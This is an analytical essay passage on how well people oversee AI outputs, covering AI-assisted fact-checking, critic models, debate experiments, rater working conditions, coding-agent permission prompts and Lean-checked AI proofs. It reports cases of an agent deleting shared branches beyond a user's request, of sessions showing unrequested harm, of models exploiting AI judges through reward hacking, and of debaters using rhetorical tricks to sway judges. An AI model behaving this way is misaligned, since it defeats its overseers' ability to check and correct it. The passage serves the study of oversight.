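The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, about phosphorus and nitrogen in lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as the truth.

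The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much weaker than today's models. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict.

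The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without the AI's help, were right on 75.1%. Taking a majority vote among several of them raised this to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both figures), still below the AI.

The routing rule accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3%. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

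Routing gives a rater sentences on which the deference baseline is low enough for her to beat, but it doesn't help her understand them. It also keeps the AI's confident mistakes away from her. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that never reached a person, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then divided raters from the same pool into ten groups of about 72 people each, and spread participants from the first experiment evenly among them. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotations the AI had selected, with links. Six groups saw combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a short debate, with one full output arguing for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The instructions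 warned everyone who had help that it could be misleading.

The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| Help | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

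Quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. But with nine forms of help to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five if the comparisons were independent.

Jain and colleagues count raters as over-relying only if help makes them significantly less accurate on the sentences where the AI's verdict is wrong. By this test, verdicts caused over-reliance when they came with reasoning or a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy, but not by enough to rule out chance. Raw search results and the debate made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong, so raters may have ignored them. The debate contained twice as much text as any other form of help.

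The table also shows how strong a rater's agreement with the AI is as evidence, measured by Goldman's ratio. Raters without help reached the AI's verdict about 1.9 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. With quotations the ratio was about 2.2, and with quotations, reasoning and verdicts it was about 1.6. Raters who saw the AI's verdict agreed with it more often, but their agreement gave the developer weaker evidence that the AI was right than agreement from raters without help.

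The researchers acknowledge that their definition is limited because it sorts sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, not by whether its evidence was good. An AI can quote the right web page and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the quotation may then do better than the AI. The experiment therefore suggests that quotations are fairly safe when the AI reasons badly from them, but it doesn't show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading.

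A rater can check a quotation by comparing it with the sentence it supports and opening the page it came from. This works well for the claim about algae, because a page about lakes may contain nearly the same claim in plain words. It works less well for "The statement is admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule." Even with an accurate quotation from Rule 803, she must still decide whether this speaker's statement meets the conditions. A verdict or a confidence score is only another source to trust. She can check reasoning if she can follow it, but these raters seem mostly to have trusted it.

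### What practice changed

To test the whole system, Jain and colleagues had 264 people judge the doubtful sentences with quotations, and combined their verdicts by majority vote. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged the doubtful sentences without help. But the 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and the later experiment was open to everyone who had already taken part. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher figure.

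A third round supports that suspicion. Raters without help were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to them gave 90.3% accuracy, practically the same as the 90.5% from routing to raters with quotations. On the doubtful sentences, raters who saw everything the AI had produced, including its confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly below the 74.1% for raters with no help. Much of the apparent gain from quotations may therefore have come from experience. Practice seems to have made raters better at checking claims, though it probably taught them little about subjects such as lakes or vitamins.

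In a separate test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without help, they did somewhat better on the sentences the AI had got wrong. But they still over-relied on the AI when they could see its reasoning and verdicts, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How often people and AI do better together

People working with an AI don't usually outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever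 did better. Part of that shortfall may be an artifact, because whichever side scores higher in an experiment has often also been lucky.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Routing by confidence uses this by giving people the cases on which they are better than the AI.

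Explanations and confidence scores, which researchers had studied heavily, made no significant difference in these experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to repeat the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of the task, as they do when an AI collects quotations and a person judges them.

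Explanations may help people only if they find out whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the studies from the 2024 review. When participants received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the human–AI combination performed 0.31 worse than the better of the human or AI alone. When they received both, it performed 0.30 better, though the estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback, and none compared otherwise identical groups with and without it. The idea is plausible because feedback can teach raters which explanations to distrust, but someone has to know the correct answers to provide it.

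### Critiques

A critique identifies particular problems in an answer, and can replace a question the reviewer can't answer with one she can. Suppose a model's answer is that Arthur's remark that Mary robbed the bank is admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule, and a lay rater can't tell whether that is true. A second model's critique is that the remark isn't hearsay, and it quotes the part of Rule 801 under which a statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. The rater now has to decide whether the party is trying to prove that Mary robbed the bank, which she can do from the facts of the case. She still depends on the quotation being accurate and complete, but she has checked the step that determines whether the answer is correct, and may understand the rule well enough to handle the next case.

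If the critic objects only that "settled case law" excludes the remark, she has another source to take on trust. If the critic finds no problem, she can't tell whether the answer is sound or the critic missed a flaw.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of computer code. For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and ranked several critiques of the code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked only whether a file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT wrote that files in another folder whose name started with "safedir" would also pass. A programmer who had missed this could confirm it in a minute by creating such a folder.

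CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by removing some of the bugs it had invented. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they did more to check what it had reported than to find what it had missed.

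McAleese and colleagues also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a comparably low rating. This comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some second raters may have accepted flaws that weren't real. In the tests with known bugs, raters could compare the critique with a description of the bug, which a reviewer of new code wouldn't have.

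AI critics and human reviewers may notice different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects and found that the two identified largely different problems. The AI reviewers caught technical errors that people often overlooked but were worse at judging what the statistics meant.

When a critique is hard to judge, another model can criticize the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this on 32 annotators with exam questions that most of them found too difficult. On the mathematics questions, annotators scored 44% alone, and the larger of the two models tested scored 63%. Annotators scored 69% when they saw two of that model's answers, 70% when they also saw two critiques, and 66% when they saw critiques of the critiques as well. On an English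 test, annotators scored 34% alone and the model scored 66%. Annotators scored 67% with the answers, 64% with the critiques added, and 72% with the critiques of the critiques added.

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, and the critiques added little consistent benefit. Deference to the model could also explain the scores. If the mathematics questions had four options, as such exams usually do, annotators who scored 44% alone knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had copied the model instead of guessing, they would have scored about 72%, more than any group with help. The same calculation gives about 70% for the English test. The annotators may have learned something from the critiques, but these scores aren't evidence of it.

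### How debate is supposed to work

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides which one has won. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with a 20-step argument, and the judge has time to check only one step. The model's opponent can point to the step that fails, so the judge doesn't have to find it. This works only if the opponent knows where the mistake is and the judge can recognize it. A lay judge may be able to decide a debate about hearsay if it depends on what a party wants to prove. But if it depends on how courts usually apply some condition, she is again in the position of Goldman's novice, choosing between experts who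 contradict each other.

The early experiments mostly used questions about stories. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help people answer such questions in 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. In a similar set-up in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and tested tasks with no text hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

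Hiding the story from the judge affects how far these results carry over. The judge could understand the story if she saw it, so a debater can help her by revealing the relevant passage. But a lay judge of a hearsay question may have all the facts and the text of the rule and still not know how to apply it.

### People judging debates in 2025 and 2026

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one verdict. Unlike in open consultancy, the researchers assigned that verdict, and it was right about half the time.

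Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When judges started with the correct answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49% kept their answer.

The adviser was right only half the time, which made it easy for debate to beat. Based on the published figures, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better adviser, they would do as well with it as with debate once it was right about 70% of the time, which today's models easily exceed on many subjects. Someone who only wants correct answers might then be better off with the adviser. But a developer who wants a check on the model has to care about the cases where it is wrong, and debate looks much better there. Judges averaged 70% accuracy with debate, compared with 37% when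 the adviser was wrong. In debates, judges also heard from two opposing sides and could check some of their claims against the sources they cited.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. They selected about half of the judges in each condition for holding a false general belief about the topic. In the debate condition, each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser arguing for an assigned side.

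The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but with about 90 judges, an accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss. When Carro and colleagues added judges from another experiment who had also read debates, accuracy was 61.3%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but these judges were still far less accurate than someone who knew the subject.

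Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge who understands every word. Their 369 participants read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They made the speeches longer, added jargon or logical fallacies, or repeated information from early in the debate to anchor the judge's opinion. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

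The result probably overstates the effect of an average bad argument, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one AI judge. But training a model to win debates would similarly favor whatever works. The study had too few participants to establish the effect of jargon or any other single technique. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, but the study did not test this. Liu and colleagues also point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it, and a judge who doesn't know the subject is less equipped to question a persuasive speech.

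Training models through debate has had encouraging results with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared it with ordinary training on AI feedback, where the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed as the model learned to exploit its mistakes. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The researchers could see this because their tasks had verifiable answers, and they consider it a critical open question whether debate would work as well on tasks where nobody can verify the answers.

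## Approval in practice: paid raters, coding agents and machine-checked proofs

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company that collects ratings or permission clicks usually doesn't know which answers are wrong, so its records show how often people approve but not how often they should have. Judging the value of real approvals requires other evidence, such as the instructions people received, the time they had and the occasional planted error.

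### What Google's contractors told Gemini raters to do

Google pays outside firms to have people rate the answers of its chatbot, Gemini. One of these firms is GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. Its guidelines used to tell raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to "please skip this task". In December 2024, new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

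Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the same instructions, but both outlets took the wording from TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance, so this isn't independent confirmation. Google's response is better evidence that the wording is right, because the company didn't dispute the quotations and a spokesperson told Engadget why the new language needn't affect Gemini's accuracy.

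One of Google's two reasons not to worry was that raters also judge style, format and other qualities, and that the instruction limited them to the parts they understood. This is partly reasonable, since a rater who knows no law can tell whether an answer about hearsay is readable and addresses the question. But she also has to know which parts she understands, and Kominsky and Keil found that people overestimate how well they know what words mean. She may well think she understands "The statement is admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule."

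The note could be more useful than the rest of the instruction. Suppose ten raters, two of them lawyers, see a false sentence about hearsay. Under the old guidelines, both lawyers mark it inaccurate and the other eight skip it. If the eight now judge it by its wording and mark it accurate, the majority label changes from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The developer can still recover the lawyers' answer by setting aside the eight marks that came with a note. The notes don't help if nobody uses them when combining the ratings, or if some of the eight didn't realize they needed to write one.

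Google's other reason was that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and only help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. If so, a wrong rating doesn't by itself change Gemini. But companies act on such measurements. If a team compares two versions of a model and releases the one with higher ratings, the raters' mistakes can affect which version people get, even if no rating is used to train it.

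The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released, which tests whether answers accurately reflect the material supplied with the question. Raters who match sentences to sources use the same method. This method catches an answer that misreports a document, but not one that relies on a document about a different kind of case.

### Time, training and pressure to agree

In September 2025, the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for The Guardian. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the article, which quotes Casilli, a sociologist who studies such work. The workers' accounts include all three causes of wrong approvals: ignorance, inattention and unclear instructions.

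One rater said he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. Recent ones covered astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he had "no knowledge", and he was told to check their accuracy. His account is hard to reconcile with Google's explanation that raters judge only what they understand. GlobalLogic also employed small groups of specialists, including people with doctorates in physics, so someone better qualified may have been available. Another worker, a writer with less than a week of training, had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

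The pace made careful checking difficult even on familiar subjects. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Recchia's participants spent about 20 minutes researching a single two-choice question and still did no better than they would have by accepting the model's answers. The writer said her supervisors at first told her to value quality over quantity, then asked her to "just get the numbers done".

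Raters also said the guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. When two raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli says such discussions can improve accuracy, but people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. A developer who sees only the final marks will count two agreeing judgments where there was only one. Keeping the marks from before the meeting would avoid this.

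Ten interviews can't show how common these conditions are, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, suggests that they aren't limited to a few people. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. AWU-CWA is a union that represents workers at Google's parent company, so it has an interest in such findings, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer.

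The problem also predates the 2024 instruction. OSnews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report that Google contract workers without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Allowing raters to skip tasks doesn't help much if they have no time to work out which ones they should skip.

Since then, the market for raters has changed in two directions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports allegations that GlobalLogic replaced experienced raters paid $28 to $32 an hour with people paid $18 to $22. Contractors laid off more than 200 raters of Google's AI products in August 2025, and Goreja (2025) writes that some of them feared they had trained the systems that replaced them. If they did, models trained on their ratings may still repeat their mistakes. At the other end,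 companies such as Mercor and Surge supply AI developers with lawyers, programmers and bankers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour and beyond. These experts know more, but a banker who receives a question about chemotherapy is no better placed to judge the answer than the writer was.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an earlier post, Anthropic gave the figure as 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

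Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that so high an approval rate suggests many users click reflexively. The rate alone can't support that conclusion. If one in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99.9% of commands, which is more than actual users do.

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked the command they saw. If users did equally well, they would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous commands in the example, and they would also reject nearly 3,000 safe ones. They would approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, so approval would be only about 1.1 times as likely for a safe command. The ratio for Shekar's lay readers of medical answers is about the same. The share of dangerous commands in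 the example is invented, but making that share ten times as high would hardly change the ratio.

### Attention and understanding at the permission prompt

The share of testers who blocked a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. To block the command, a tester had to read it and recognize the danger. If everyone who did both blocked it, the share who blocked it equals the share who read it times the share of those readers who recognized the danger. If testers' ability to recognize the danger didn't change, the share who read the command fell by about 70%, no matter how many testers could recognize the danger.

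The same calculation doesn't explain the 17%. Perhaps all the testers would have recognized the command but only 17% read it, or perhaps they all read it but only 17% knew what it would do. Anthropic could narrow this down by showing testers the command again after the session, with plenty of time, and asking what it does.

Fatigue is the most natural explanation for the decline, but it may account for only part of it unless Anthropic chose the position of the planted command at random. Each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the late group.

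Some real permission prompts require knowledge as well as attention. In a case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. A user who didn't know which part of the command refers to the server would approve the deletion even after reading every word of the prompt.

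Users seem more demanding when the agent presents a plan for a task, rejecting 39% of plans compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is mostly in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone whether it describes what she wants. She can reject it because she prefers another approach, even if she can't tell whether the plan would work.

This fits the idea that people object more when they understand what they are reading, but there are other possible explanations. Plans come up less often, so users have less chance to form a habit of accepting them. Rejecting a plan may also be the usual way to ask for a change. And if 40% of plans are unsatisfactory, a 39% rejection rate doesn't show more careful review than a 3% rate for commands that are nearly all safe. An experiment that planted a harmful step in some plans would show whether people notice technical mistakes in plans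 or only departures from what they asked for.

### Testers, users and the company's interest

The testers worked in an environment the vendor had set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Either fact could distort the result. Testers may be more careful than usual because they are being evaluated, or less careful because nobody needs the files. A programmer working on her own project has more to lose and knows which files matter.

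However, actual users don't seem to be much more vigilant. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Some of these users may have had good reasons, such as working on a disposable copy, but they weren't reviewing commands.

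Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, and 2.4% of those that used the automated check, called auto mode, as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is weak because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. But the 6.3% shows that people approve harmful actions outside experiments too.

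The tester study also shows how much human approval would add to the automated check. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
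| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the check missed were probably harder for people to recognize too, as in Berger's datasets, where people often made the same mistakes as the AI.

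Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. That doesn't make the figures wrong. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether people or the check would wrongly block more safe commands.

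The study also measured typical testers rather than careful reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. That advice makes sense only if the reviewer is quite different from most of the testers, for example because she sees few prompts and knows the system well.

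### What Lean certifies

Mathematicians now approve AI-written proofs that are far too long for anyone to read, because they have deliberately divided the work between people and programs called proof checkers. The best-known proof checker is Lean. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes, the statement is true as defined, and nobody has to trust the author or read the argument.

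People still have to check that the definitions and the statement are right. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Suppose someone defines "prime" in Lean as "odd number" and then proves that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two "primes". The proof is trivial, since any such number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept it. A reader who sees only the final statement will assume that "prime" has its usual meaning and miss the mistake.

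Real mismatches are subtler. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers, which can't be negative. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean.

In Marconi's terms, Lean takes over the inferential part of the work, the connections between formal expressions. It can't supply the referential part, which is knowing whether the expression named "prime" applies to the prime numbers. A lay reader can run Lean as well as a mathematician can, so she needs help only with the definitions.

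The length of a proof therefore matters much less than the difficulty of its statement. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts that proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 24 working years to read at ten seconds a line. But the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and any number theorist can check those lines and the definitions they use. For a set of results that OpenAI released, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so at that stage an AI had done even this check.

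The certificate covers the formal proof but not the accompanying paper. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI system that, without using a proof checker, found nontrivial mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own models had missed all of these mistakes. A sound formal proof can come with a faulty explanation, so someone who learns the argument from the paper may learn it wrong.

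Formalizing a proof can also lead to corrections in a paper that people had already accepted. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove a theorem in quantum complexity theory, as described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. The work corrected some conditions and error bounds in the published proof. The team had to guard against "statement drift", in which the formal statement moves away from the intended theorem during a long project. They guided the agents with a shared blueprint of the argument and supervised the work themselves.

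### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

When a theorem's statement is itself hard to understand, people have to rely on experts to check it. OpenAI produced a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The company gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who checked it before making it public. The chair, the physicist David Gross, won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the prize problem to which the result belongs, so he was unusually well placed to say whether the theorem matched the problem.

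Early in November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal treatment. They left checking the individual steps of the proof to Lean.

In the committee's statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

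Lean would have accepted the first theorem whether or not the construction later passed the stronger tests. Someone who relied only on the certificate would have had the same grounds for approving it in either case, like the rater who marks the hearsay sentence accurate in two countries with different rules. The committee's approval adds information because its members could have found that the construction was not "Yang–Mills theory". They could do this without reading the whole proof, as long as they knew what physicists mean by the term precisely enough to write a test for it.

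Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish who deserves credit. The committee found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on.

Some people had criticized the committee for holding back the proof while checking it. The committee replied that these shortcomings were a good argument for a short, fixed delay, so that readers receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that the physics community should set any policy on delays, and released all its remaining OpenAI material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of. This is better than simply approving or rejecting each item, because readers can tell which results the experts have approved and which they have only passed on.

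A theorem can fall short of its announcement in more than one way. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, whereas the famous prize problem doesn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published material was narrower than the announcement suggested. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), critics also questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Anyone who knows the prize problem can spot the outside force, but only someone who can read the Lean definitions can judge whether the two statements match.

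### Believing a proof before understanding it

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, some with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years but found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two of the main claims, and it assembled them from different parts of the paper.

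If Moshkovitz had needed Astra to check the proof, she would have been relying on one OpenAI model to check another's work. Because the result had a Lean certificate, she needed Astra only to help her understand the argument. A mistake in its explanation could mislead her about why the theorem is true, but the certificate would still establish that it is true.

Other experts rely on reports of certificates they haven't examined. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responds to a proof that resolves a problem he had left open in 2016. He presumed it was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", although he hadn't yet had time to study it. This is ordinary epistemic deference, and it is quite reasonable for someone deciding what to believe. But Yuen's presumption doesn't add to the evidence for the proof, since he would have presumed the same about any proof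 that came with such a report.

A later case had both a certificate and experts who had worked through the argument. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. A formula's degree, *d*, is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The conjecture says that unless the output is nearly constant, at least one input has a noticeable influence on it, with a minimum that depends on *d* and not on the total number of inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, proved the conjecture with a minimum of roughly 1/*d*⁶, so doubling the degree can reduce the guaranteed influence by a factor of about 64.

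The result matters for quantum computing because such a formula can describe the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes". An ordinary computer can look up the most influential input, then the most influential of those that remain, and so on until the rest hardly affect the answer. This lets it imitate the quantum algorithm on most sets of inputs without vastly more lookups. As PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains, quantum computers therefore can't be exponentially faster on random inputs of this kind.

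Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that he hasn't yet understood the proof and is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believes the proof because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone over it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have already written their own exposition.

His two reasons protect against different mistakes. A proof checker guards against errors in the proof, like those in an attempted proof he wrote about in 2019 that later turned out to be fallacious. The experts can notice if the formal theorem doesn't match the conjecture, and they can explain why the result is true. Aaronson can also help check that the two match without following the proof, because he and Ambainis formulated the conjecture. Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, and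 this one meets that requirement in an unusual way, by ending with a program that has checked every step and a few people who understand the argument.

People could still misunderstand the result despite the certificate. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that the proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that it rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. The proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, for instance, because that algorithm exploits a repeating pattern rather than random input. A lay reader who trusted both the certificate and Domingos would have misunderstood what the theorem implies, even though the theorem is true.

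## Designing oversight around what reviewers understand

The committee on Yang–Mills theory relied on Lean to check the steps of the proof and judged only whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Most technical outputs have no equivalent of Lean, but a developer can still ask reviewers questions they are competent to answer and measure how often their answers are wrong.

### Recording what an approval rests on

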